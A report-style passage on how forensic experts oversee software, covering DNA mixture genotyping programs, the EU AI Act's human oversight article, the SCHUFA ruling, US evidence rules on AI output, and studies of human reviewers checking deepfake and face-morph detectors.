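Suppose the laboratory also swabs the envelope and finds DNA from more than one person. According to *Developments in forensic DNA analysis*, such mixtures have become more common because laboratories can now get profiles from the tiny amounts of DNA left on objects people have handled.

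A standard DNA profile records how often a short sequence repeats at each of about 20 places in the genome. A person has two of these numbers at each place, one from each parent, and laboratory equipment displays them as peaks. If there is plenty of DNA from one person, an analyst can read the numbers, look up how common they are and multiply the frequencies.

In a DNA mixture, the contributors' peaks can overlap. Suppose two people contributed, one more than the other, and the peaks at one place are 12, 14 and 15. The main contributor might have 12 and 14 and the minor one 14 and 15, or the main contributor might have 15 twice and the minor one 12 and 14. There are 12 such possibilities, so twenty places like this would give about 4 × 10²¹ combinations. Real mixtures can be harder to interpret, because stray peaks turn up and some real peaks fail to appear when there is little DNA.

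Analysts therefore use probabilistic genotyping software. STRmix, one of the main programs, works by repeated simulation. It proposes an explanation, such as a pair of genotypes and an amount of DNA from each person, and calculates how well that explanation predicts the observed peak heights. It then keeps or discards the proposal accordingly and tries a slightly different one. Over many rounds, explanations that predict the peaks well come up more often, and the program uses these frequencies to estimate how probable each genotype is.

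In simplified form, the likelihood ratio for a suspect at one place is

likelihood ratio = probability that the contributor has the suspect's genotype, given the peaks / share of the population with that genotype

If the program assigns this genotype a probability of 60% and 5% of people have it, the ratio is 12 in favour of the suspect having contributed. If the program assigns it a probability of 1%, the ratio is 0.2, or 5 to 1 against. The program combines the results from all the DNA locations into one overall ratio.

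An analyst cannot check this by hand for a difficult mixture, but she still makes several decisions that affect the answer. She chooses the propositions, for example "the suspect and one unknown person" against "two unknown people". If the suspect says his brother packed the envelope, the second proposition has to change, because brothers share much of their DNA. She or her laboratory also sets the height below which a peak counts as noise. Raising this threshold excludes more stray peaks but also discards more real ones.

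The analyst usually also decides how many people contributed. Since a person has at most two numbers at each place, five real peaks at one place require at least three people. Fewer peaks don't prove fewer people, because different people may share numbers. According to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, newer versions of STRmix let the analyst leave the number of contributors undecided between two consecutive values.

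Finally, the expert judges whether the result is plausible. If one place in the DNA profile shows two tall peaks and nothing else, and the program gives the main contributor a different genotype there, something has probably gone wrong. Laboratories test in advance whether the program's results agree with expert judgment. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* lists validation studies that checked whether STRmix's results matched manual interpretation and experts' expectations.

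This check works best on simple mixtures, where the software is least necessary. Adamowicz, Rambo and Clarke (2022), in *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software*, note that interpretation by hand becomes unreliable for complex mixtures. They tested their program in over 2,600 analyses of more than 280 mixtures they had made, each with two to five contributors. For a difficult sample, the analyst has to rely on tests like these, much as an expert using an opaque deepfake detector relies on its error rates.

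*When algorithms testify* (2026) accurately describes the process as not fully automatic, since an analyst oversees the important decisions. But she has less freedom than a fingerprint examiner. She can reject the program's ratio, or correct an input and run the program again, though she can't change a ratio of 10,000 to 500 on her own judgment, because she has no other way of arriving at a number.

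### Two programs and one sample

In *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, Thompson (2023) describes a criminal case in which two programs assessed the same DNA evidence. Both results supported the proposition that the defendant had not contributed, but STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on which population's frequencies were used.

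The difference could have decided a case. Suppose a juror thought, on the other evidence, that the odds were 100 to 1 that the defendant's DNA was in the sample. A ratio of 24 against his having contributed would lower those odds to 100 to 24, or a probability of about 81%. A ratio of 1.2 million would lower them to 1 to 12,000.

Small differences at each place in the genome could have produced the large gap between the two programs' results. If the result at each of 20 places favours the defendant by a factor of 1.17, the combined factor is about 23. If the factor at each place is 2.2, the combined factor is about 7 million. These factors are invented to illustrate how small differences in assumptions can accumulate where an analyst would hardly notice them.

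Thompson concludes that such programs rest on a "lattice of contestable assumptions". He calls for tests on samples that closely resemble the evidence, and for clearer reporting standards.

The replies dispute what the comparison shows. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), in *Comments arising from WJ Thompson "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping"*, object that the two programs received different inputs, and write that the outputs become more similar when the inputs do. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele and so has an interest in the matter, maintains in *TrueAllele solves uninterpretable DNA in mother and daughter double homicide* that both programs were right, given their different methods and data. It also reports that changing the peak threshold in STRmix moved the likelihood ratio across 12 orders of magnitude.

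If the critics are right, the case is weaker evidence against the programs and stronger evidence that their users' choices matter. Courts should examine a threshold that can change the result a trillionfold as closely as they examine the program's code. The person who chose the threshold may have set it years earlier for all the laboratory's cases, and may never testify.

Thompson's case is also only one example, and its sample was small and difficult. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* reports much closer agreement between STRmix and another program, EuroForMix. The two programs' ratios for mixtures generally differed by less than a factor of 10. STRmix's results were also consistent in a validation study with 31 laboratories and 2,825 mixtures. An analyst who runs only one program on one sample doesn't know whether another program would give a similar ratio or a very different one, as in Thompson's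 case.

The expert can test how much her choices matter by repeating the DNA analysis with other defensible thresholds and numbers of contributors. If the likelihood ratio stays between 10,000 and 50,000, her choices hardly matter. If it ranges from 24 to several million, she should report that range instead of one figure from the middle. The laboratory should decide in advance which alternatives to test.

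### Six levels of reliance on software

Swofford and Champod propose a scale for how far a forensic conclusion depends on software. It runs from 0 to 5, like the car industry's scale for automated driving. Its levels describe whose evaluation the conclusion rests on, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe who selects and carries out an action.

| Level | When the examiner uses the software | What settles a conflict | Basis of the conclusion |
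|---|---|---|---|
| **0: No algorithm** | Never, apart from searching and storage | Does not arise | Expert's opinion |
| **1: Assistance** | After forming an opinion, if she wishes | Her discretion | Expert's opinion |
| **2: Quality control** | Always, after forming an opinion | Written procedure | Expert's opinion, with support from the output |
| **3: Informed evaluation** | Always, before forming an opinion | Written procedure | Output, with support from the expert |
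| **4: Dominated evaluation** | She only checks that it suits the evidence and runs correctly | Written procedure | Output |
| **5: Algorithm only** | No person takes part | Does not arise | Output |

Suppose the examiner decides that a suspect left the mark on the envelope, but software rates the agreement below the laboratory's minimum. She can report her opinion anyway at Level 1, but not at Level 2, where the laboratory has to resolve the conflict by a written procedure. She therefore has less control at Level 2, even though Swofford and Champod still count the human as the main basis for the conclusion. This may be an improvement because, as they point out, nothing at Level 1 prevents an examiner from wrongly ignoring the software whenever it disagrees with her.

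They place ordinary fingerprint work at Level 0, despite the database search, because the software has no substantive role in evaluating the mark. That describes the evaluation fairly but doesn't account for the prints the search has already excluded. Two examiners at Level 0 may have very different options if one compares a mark with prints from three named suspects and the other with the 20 highest-ranked candidates from a search of 10 million fingers.

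DNA mixture interpretation fits best at Level 4. Swofford and Champod designed the scale for evidence such as fingerprints and don't assign DNA a level, but they describe the program's output as the "sole basis" of the information it provides. A court can accept or disregard the output, but has no separate human opinion to rely on instead. The fit isn't perfect, because an analyst who chooses the propositions and the number of contributors does more than check that someone has run the software correctly.

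ENFSI's image procedure is harder to assign to a level. The examiner sees the detector's score before she forms her opinion, as at Level 3, but the case leader is not bound by a minimum score and can disregard the detector as freely as an examiner at Level 1. The detector is only one of several methods, but it would dominate the conclusion if the metadata and visible traces were uninformative, which is likely with a good fake sent through a messaging app. The level can therefore differ from one video to the next under the same written procedure.

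The three procedures differ in how much the expert could still say if a judge excluded the software's output. The fingerprint examiner could still give her opinion, though she might never have found the candidate without the search. The case leader would still have the metadata and the frames, but might have to weaken her conclusion. The DNA analyst could say almost nothing about a complex mixture.

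For fingerprints, Swofford and Champod recommend starting with a short trial at Level 1 and aiming for Level 2 or 3. They consider Level 5 practical only for high-quality prints, such as full sets taken from known people, and not for partial marks. Before any of this, they want laboratories to provide education and training, write protocols, validate and verify the software, test its users and keep monitoring both.

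Swofford and Champod themselves write that, from a scientific point of view, laboratories should be less cautious and move quickly to the higher levels, where results are more consistent. They cite a review of 136 studies in which statistical methods were on average about 10% more accurate than human experts at tasks such as medical diagnosis and predicting parole violations. Those tasks differ from comparing a smudged mark with a print, and the software available for fingerprints ignores some details that examiners use. Their reason for recommending a gradual route has more to do with acceptance, since people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake they would forgive in a person.

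Stakeholders in the American justice system are also divided. Swofford and Champod (2022), in *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, report that some expect algorithms to bring more rigour, while others fear that opaque tools make evidence harder for a defendant to challenge. Both concerns can apply to the same case. If the bribery trial included the fingerprint and the DNA from the envelope, the defence would want to ask how often the fingerprint examiner errs on marks of this quality, and whether the right person could have been missing from her list. For the DNA, it would do better to ask who set the peak threshold and what ratio the program gives at the next reasonable value.

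## What European and American law requires of the human

ENFSI's manuals are only advice, but a laboratory must obey the law. In the European Union, the AI Act regulates the detector, and data protection law regulates decisions about people. In American federal courts, the rules of evidence regulate what an expert may tell a jury. None of these laws uses the phrase "human in control", and they set different requirements for the person who works with the software.

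### The five abilities in Article 14

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires providers, usually the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider can build safeguards into the software or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

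One requirement is to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it behaves abnormally. In the bribery example, the examiner would need to know that compression by a messaging app raises the detector's false positive rate from 5% to 30%. She can learn this only from the provider or from tests.

The human must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough independent checks. This is a modest requirement, since someone can know about the bias and still defer to the software.

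The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. Displaying a score of 0.91 as "91% fake" would make this harder, because the score isn't a probability.

Fourth, the overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system in a particular situation. An examiner lacks this ability if the laboratory's software copies the detector's classification into the report and locks the field.

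The last ability is to stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar. This matters little in a laboratory where a detector scores one file at a time, but more on a platform that screens every upload.

The overseer does not have to use these abilities on any given item. Article 26 requires the deployer to give overseers the competence, training, authority and support they need, as *EU AI Act Human Oversight* explains. A reviewer with 20 seconds for each flag may have the authority to reject it but has little support for doing so.

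It is difficult to tell whether an organisation complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. European standards bodies have been drafting a standard that covers human oversight, and Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published guidance on Article 14, the *Human Oversight Guideline*.

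Brandner and Louban note that some German police forces develop their own AI. Such a force is both provider and deployer, so it must design the oversight measures as well as find people to carry them out. Brandner and Louban suggest creating posts that combine technical and investigative knowledge. They also found that responsibility for digital tools was often unclear and that the police needed a better way of dealing with errors.

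### Two people for a face match

Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by comparing their faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover deepfake detectors, which classify a file instead of identifying a person.

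A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors were independent, both would confirm only 1% of false matches. But suppose a fifth of false matches are close lookalikes, which each reviewer confirms 46% of the time, and each confirms only 1% of the rest. Each reviewer's overall error rate is still 10%, but both would now confirm about 4.2% of false matches. The second check helps least with lookalikes, which searches of large databases tend to produce.

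The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force therefore can't exempt itself for lack of staff, but a legislature can exempt it. The requirement for the five abilities would still apply.

### Does the Act require human control?

The forensic literature sometimes describes the Act in stronger terms than its text supports. *Media Forensic Considerations of the Usage of Artificial Intelligence*, written while the Act was still in draft, says the Act would make AI a form of decision support in which the human operator "remains in control of the system" and would keep the human "in the loop". Article 14 uses the term "human oversight" and neither of those phrases. Human in the loop is only one of the Expert Group's three forms of oversight.

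A platform could let a detector label videos automatically while a trained employee watched its performance and could reverse any label or stop the system. If the EU AI Act classified that detector as high-risk, this arrangement might satisfy the Act's human oversight requirement in Article 14, even though no person decided most of the labels.

Article 14 covers part of the definition of human control given earlier in the report. It requires that the overseer be able to understand the output and reject it. It does not require that she choose the propositions, be able to report that the evidence is inconclusive, or defend her reasoning to anyone. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the deployer must provide that explanation, not the individual overseer.

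The Act therefore does not require human control. A laboratory could meet Article 14 without giving its examiners control, although giving them full control would probably satisfy most of the article's requirements.

### When a police detector is high-risk

The Commission's 2021 proposal listed police tools for detecting deepfakes as high-risk. The final Act dropped that entry, but Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes systems that law enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence during an investigation or prosecution. A detector that police use to decide whether the bribery video is genuine seems to fit that description well.

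The classification depends on the provider's intended use for the system and on who uses it. A detector sold for moderating social media is not high-risk merely because it detects deepfakes. If a police force adapts it for evaluating evidence, the force may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. The category for law enforcement does not cover an expert who runs the same detector for the defence. If a court commissions the analysis, the detector may fall under a separate category for systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts.

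A provider can also avoid the classification by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a preparatory task. A vendor would find it hard to argue that a detector only prepares the examiner's assessment if its score influenced her conclusion. The argument would be much easier to make for software that only sorts files by date.

A morph detector at a border gate may fall outside the EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems, because the migration and border category includes systems that recognise or identify people but excludes the verification of travel documents. The officer who inspects a flagged traveller might therefore do the same job as a police examiner without the protection of Article 14's human oversight rules.

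These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has delayed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including police detectors, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to Article 14 itself.

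### Fifteen requirements and a source of error

*Media Forensic Considerations of the Usage of Artificial Intelligence* bases its 15 requirements for high-risk AI on the Expert Group's definitions and the draft Act, and compares them with documents from German authorities, UNESCO, NIST and Interpol. Twelve should always apply, including cybersecurity, known error rates and decisions that someone can explain. The other three concern legal conditions, ethical guidelines and well-being, and may vary between countries or change over time.

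The paper warns that adding a person to a system can introduce new errors. An examiner may misinterpret the output or notice only what confirms her view. The way the software presents its result can make either mistake more likely. The paper criticizes researchers for putting enormous effort into measuring AI performance and very little into how systems communicate their results.

Suppose two laboratories run the same detector on the bribery video. One displays "FAKE" in red above the official's face. The other displays the score of 0.91, the version number and a note that the detector flags 30% of genuine videos with similar compression. The examiners' error rates may differ even though the detector's error rate is the same, and a test of the detector alone would not reveal the difference.

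Explanations can also mislead. According to the paper, LIME, a popular method for highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a classification, may not give reproducible results with its default settings. Two examiners might then see different parts of the same face highlighted, and each might find an apparent flaw in the part highlighted for them.

To evaluate explanations, the paper adds five items to an existing ten-item questionnaire. Users report, for example, whether they understood an explanation without help and whether repeating the analysis gave the same result. Their answers could reveal a confusing screen, but a person may also feel well informed by a misleading one. A laboratory would learn more by giving examiners files of known origin and counting their errors with different displays. The paper recommends including user feedback in proficiency testing and providing special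 training in recognising the detector's mistakes.

In the paper's comparison table, the requirement for a usable interface has no counterpart in the draft Act. That is a little harsh, since Article 14 mentions "appropriate human-machine interface tools", though it does not specify how to test whether those tools help.

### Decisions that software may not make alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises. If the exception is based on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, put their own case and contest the decision.

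The Law Enforcement Directive, rather than the GDPR, generally governs police work on criminal offences. Article 11 of the Directive requires member states to ban solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects on a person or significantly affect them, unless the law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards that include a right to human intervention. The article has no exceptions for consent or contracts, which makes sense because a suspect cannot consent freely.

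An organisation might try to avoid both provisions by having an employee approve every result. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a version of this problem in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and passes the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general account of its method, but withheld how it weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

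The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have had no effective protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have been required to explain it.

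### Applying the SCHUFA test to a detector

The judgment is about credit scores under the GDPR, so applying it to forensic detectors involves some guesswork. However, the Directive's wording is similar, and forensic detectors raise the same underlying question of whether a person's formal decision merely passes on a result from software.

The closest parallel would be a passport office whose officers reject every application that a morph detector flags, without looking at other photographs. The score would then determine the outcome much as it did at the bank, and a court could reasonably treat it as the decision. That argument is much weaker if officers investigate each flag and sometimes clear the applicant.

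A forensic examiner who adopts a detector's score is a harder case, because her report does not usually affect anyone until someone else acts on it. Suppose the police seize the phones of people they suspect of fabricating video evidence. If the examiner follows the detector's flag in 99% of cases, and the police act on her report in 95% of those, about 94% of flags lead to a seizure, so the score determines nearly all the outcomes even though two people approve each seizure.

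The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell whether an examiner merely approves the detector's score, since a careful examiner with an excellent detector would also agree with it 99% of the time. A laboratory could show that she did more than approve the score by withholding it until she had recorded her own observations.

A criminal trial is further from the SCHUFA case, because a flag does not almost always lead to a particular verdict. In the earlier example, a jury given the same likelihood ratio could reach opposite views of the video, depending on the witnesses or border records. A court that relied so heavily on the other evidence would not draw strongly on the score. The score might still determine an earlier step, such as whether the police arrested the official.

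### Rule 702 and the Daubert questions

American federal courts approach the human role indirectly, by asking whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 allows a qualified expert to give an opinion if the party calling her shows that four things are more likely than not:

1. Her knowledge will help the jury or judge to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
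2. Her testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It results from reliable principles and methods.
4. Her opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The third requirement draws on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 case in which two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to examine whether an expert's method is scientifically sound, and suggested several questions. They are a guide, and a judge can add others. The answers for the detector in the bribery case might look like this:

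| Question from *Daubert* | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Can people test the method, and have they? | Yes, but perhaps not on compressed phone videos |
| Has it undergone peer review and publication? | Often for research detectors, less often for commercial ones |
| What is its known or potential error rate? | 5% false positives on clean files, but 30% after compression |
| Do standards control how people use it? | There are manuals and laboratory procedures, but a supplier's unannounced updates can undermine them |
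| Does the relevant scientific community generally accept it? | Hard to claim for detectors that often fail on new generators |

The fourth requirement of Rule 702 may matter more than any of these answers. It favours an examiner who has tested the detector on clips from the same phone model over one who cites only a research benchmark.

*Daubert* also requires testimony to "fit" the dispute. The Court's example was that evidence about the phases of the moon may help show whether a certain night was dark, but not whether someone behaved irrationally that night. A detector trained on the wrong kind of fake has the same problem. Unlike Article 14, the fit requirement therefore covers the choice of propositions.

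Rule 702 applies to AI that an expert uses to reach her conclusion, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that proposes changes to the federal rules of evidence. An expert can satisfy the rule by showing that a program works well on material like that in the case, even if she could not have produced the result herself. The rule does not require that she could have overridden the software.

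### AI evidence without an expert

Instead of an expert, a prosecutor might call the police officer who uploaded the bribery video to a detector. The officer could tell the jury that the software had classified the video as genuine, but could not explain what that result meant. Furman's committee worried that Rule 702 does not clearly cover a witness who merely "pressed the button". In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

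The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. Under the version reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same testimony from a human witness would have to meet them. The output of basic scientific instruments would be exempt.

The public comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Furman reports that some commenters, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, considered a rule timely because parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others wanted to wait until there was a clear problem.

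According to the U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), one witness searched but had found no case by January 2026 in which a party tried to offer conclusions from generative AI without an expert. This does not contradict the other side, because face recognition, the committee's example, is not generative AI.

Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, a bar association, was among them, according to Proskauer. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) objected that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. The worry is understandable, since a rule on how to present AI output without an expert can look like permission to do so.

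The committee then redrafted the rule. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. It would also ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The expert would establish that the evidence was admissible but might not have to testify before the jury. In its draft note, the committee acknowledges that the opponent would then have no person to cross-examine, and suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume that a machine's output is reliable.

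The note would also help courts assess opaque detectors. It tells judges to ask whether the training data suit the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have had access to it and whether someone can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude that result. But an expert could still get it admitted by describing the system's training and showing, for example with validation studies, that its error rate is low. For the bribery video, she would need error rates for compressed files and a supplier that had kept the version of the detector that gave the score of 0.91.

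Neither version is law. In May 2026 the committee decided not to act for the time being, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at a meeting in Boston on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" their AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

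### Challenging a video as a deepfake

The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for evidence that one side calls a deepfake, but is holding it in reserve. The official's lawyer would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated the video. The prosecutor would then have to show that the video was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual.

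A detector's flag might not be enough for the first step. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 3 makes fabrication more likely than not only if the probability of fabrication was above 25% before the flag. The border records that placed the official abroad would easily raise the probability that far, but a bare claim that deepfakes are common would not.

Only 15 of 931 judges who answered a survey had handled a case in which a party challenged evidence as a deepfake, according to N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA*. N+ also reports that Shira Anderson, a policy adviser at OpenAI, told an October meeting that she did not think there would be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images in the future. If she is right, lawyers will depend more on metadata, witnesses and original devices than on detectors.

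### Three arrangements compared

An arrangement can satisfy one of these rules and fail another. The table applies all three to the same laboratory, although no laboratory would normally be subject to all of them.

| Arrangement | Article 14: can a person intervene? | SCHUFA test: does a person really decide? | Rule 702: is the evidence reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An examiner has the training and authority to reject any score, but adopts every one unchecked | Probably | Probably not, if the authorities act on her reports almost automatically | Doubtful, since she cannot show that the score is reliable for this file |
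| An analyst must report the output of a thoroughly validated program and cannot reject it | No | Probably not, if the authorities act on her reports almost automatically | Possibly |
| An examiner disregards the score of an untested detector and relies on metadata and the original phone | Only partly, because she does not know the detector's limits | Yes | Not for the score, but possibly for her other findings |

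The second arrangement, in which the analyst can override the program, is the most troublesome. If the program's error rate is lower than hers, her overrides could make the evidence worse. A European legislator might still want her to have that power, because validation tests cannot cover every case and someone has to be able to act when the program produces an obviously absurd result. An American judge applying Rule 702 would first want to know how often the program errs on samples like the one in the case.

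## Do human reviewers correct a detector's errors?

Letting an analyst override a program improves the evidence only if she mostly does so when the program is wrong. The claim that human review reduces errors therefore depends on three premises:

1. People make different errors from the detector.
2. People can tell when the detector is wrong.
3. The procedure lets them act on their own judgement.

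How many of a detector's errors a reviewer corrects depends on how often she defers to it. In a hypothetical case, a detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine items as fake, and a reviewer who never saw its output would also misjudge 10% of those items as fake. If she judges every flagged item independently, 0.5% of genuine items end up classified as fake. If she instead follows the detector in 70% of flagged cases and judges the rest independently, she accepts 73% of the false flags (the 70%, plus a tenth of the other 30%). As a result, 3.65% of genuine items end up classified as fake, about seven times as many.

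| What the reviewer does | False flags she removes, out of 500 | Genuine items still classified as fake, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 500 |
| Judges every flagged item independently | 450 | 50 |
| Follows the detector in 70% of flagged cases | 135 | 365 |

The records may look the same in the last two rows, since a qualified person has approved or rejected every flag in both.

When a reviewer follows the detector, her agreement also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the detector catches 95% of fakes, and the reviewer working alone would recognise 90% of those. If she judges independently, the two together flag 85.5% of fakes and 0.5% of genuine items, a likelihood ratio of 171. If she follows the detector in 70% of cases, the ratio is only about 25, not much better than the 19 for the detector alone. An expert who testifies that the software and her own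 examination both point to a fake may therefore lead the jury to give the evidence far too much weight.

Even an independent reviewer may not reduce the errors to 0.5%. That figure is correct only if she errs on 10% of the genuine items that the detector wrongly flagged, and those may be unusually difficult. If she errs on 10% of ordinary genuine items but on 40% of the wrongly flagged ones, 2% of all genuine items remain wrongly classified.

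### Different errors or the same ones

People are poor at spotting well-made face morphs. Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019), in *Face morphing attacks*, blended pairs of faces equally and removed the visible traces with Photoshop. When 40 people judged single pictures on a screen, those who had read tips on recognising morphs were right 57.1% of the time and the others 53.7%, when guessing would give 50%. In a separate experiment with 80 people, practice with feedback did not help. A basic statistical model did better, with 68.4% accuracy over 100 random splits of the pictures, each with 172 for training and 20 for testing.

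The researchers also had students show printed photographs to 1,410 strangers on campus and ask, "Is the image a photo of me?" The strangers accepted 49% of the morphs. Of the 470 people who saw a morph, only 15 mentioned anything like digital manipulation before the students told them about morphs.

Kramer and colleagues conclude that security agencies should concentrate on software rather than training. But they compared only the accuracy of the people and the model, and did not check whether both misjudged the same pictures. A weak reviewer could still help if she misjudged different pictures from the model, although she would also introduce some errors. The people who had read the tips classified 59% of morphs and 45% of genuine portraits as morphs. If they reviewed a detector's flags with the same error rates, they would clear 55% of the false flags but also 41% of the morphs it had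 correctly flagged.

People do better at deciding whether two photographs show the same person, especially if this is their job. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, tested several groups on difficult pairs of faces. According to UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), the groups included examiners who write reports for courts, reviewers who make quicker decisions, such as those on visa applications, and "super-recognisers" with a natural talent for faces. All three groups were more accurate than students, although individual scores varied widely. Of four neural networks built between 2015 and 2017, the newest scored above the median examiner.

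Averaging the ratings of several examiners improved accuracy considerably. Averaging one examiner's rating with the best network's was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings. This suggests that the network and the examiners made partly different errors, though some of the gain may be due to the network's high accuracy. The researchers combined the ratings by calculation, so no examiner had to decide whether to accept the network's rating.

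*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* supports the idea that errors differ. In the study, 37 super-recognisers, 16 forensic examiners, 19 laboratories and 10 neural networks took an ENFSI proficiency test. Their accuracy was similarly high, but they approached the task differently. The super-recognisers decided quickly and leaned towards "same person", which could incriminate the wrong person in a criminal case. The examiners were slower and leaned neither way. The networks' responses followed another pattern.

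Whether human reviewers can correct a deepfake detector's errors depends on the material. *Deepfake detection* (2020) compared people with two algorithms on 60 fake and 60 genuine videos. The algorithms did poorly on fakes that people found very easy to spot. In *Is this real?*, a neural network was excellent at classifying face images, while people performed at chance and tended to accept fakes as real. On videos, people did better than the algorithm, which tended to classify genuine videos as fake. A reviewer might therefore correct many of that algorithm's false positives on videos, but could do little to improve the network's classification of still images.

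In *Warning*, speech detectors separated real from fake clips perfectly when the clips resembled their training data. On unfamiliar clips, their AUC fell to 25%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because they often gave genuine clips higher fake scores than actual fakes. People had an AUC of about 74%, so they would have been a valuable check on the detectors only when the clips were unfamiliar.

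These studies tested particular detectors, some now old, on the fakes of their time. People's advantage may be shrinking as fakes improve. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of deepfake face images and reports that untrained people often performed near chance on high-quality fakes. A laboratory should not assume that its examiners will notice what its detector misses just because people did so with cruder fakes.

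### Knowing when the detector is wrong

A reviewer who makes different errors from the detector must still decide which of them is right when they disagree. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*, studied this choice in two online experiments with 15,016 participants. People and the leading detection model of the time were similarly accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. In one part of the study, participants judged a video, then saw the model's estimate and could revise their answer.

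*Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports that participants' accuracy rose from 66% without the model to 73% with it. But Groh and colleagues also found that participants often became less accurate after seeing a wrong prediction. Participants therefore adopted some of the model's mistakes even though they improved on average, so a person whose genuine video is wrongly flagged can't rely on a reviewer to correct the error.

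The size of the combination's gain over the model is less clear, because it depends on which videos one uses to measure the model's accuracy. *Diverse Misinformation* gives that accuracy as 65%, but Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, put it at 78% on the 54 videos they analysed from the experiment.

People can also reject good advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants used a model to help them detect deception. When the model was 90% accurate, participants were only 76% accurate, so they would have done better by copying its every answer. With a much weaker model, they were 57% accurate, which was not significantly better than the model alone.

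A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI were on average less accurate than whichever of the two was better alone. As *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* summarises the pattern, the combination tends to help when people are better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI is better. Even so, people often do better with AI advice than without it.

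Overconfidence may be part of the problem. *Unmasking Illusions* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2024) compared people with five deepfake detectors on 40 videos and found that the participants overestimated their ability to detect fakes. Participants in *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) were also more confident than their accuracy justified. They judged videos from two collections, were told the correct answers, and then judged the same videos again. Accuracy rose to about 68% on both collections, but participants changed 18% to 20% of their initially correct answers to wrong ones.

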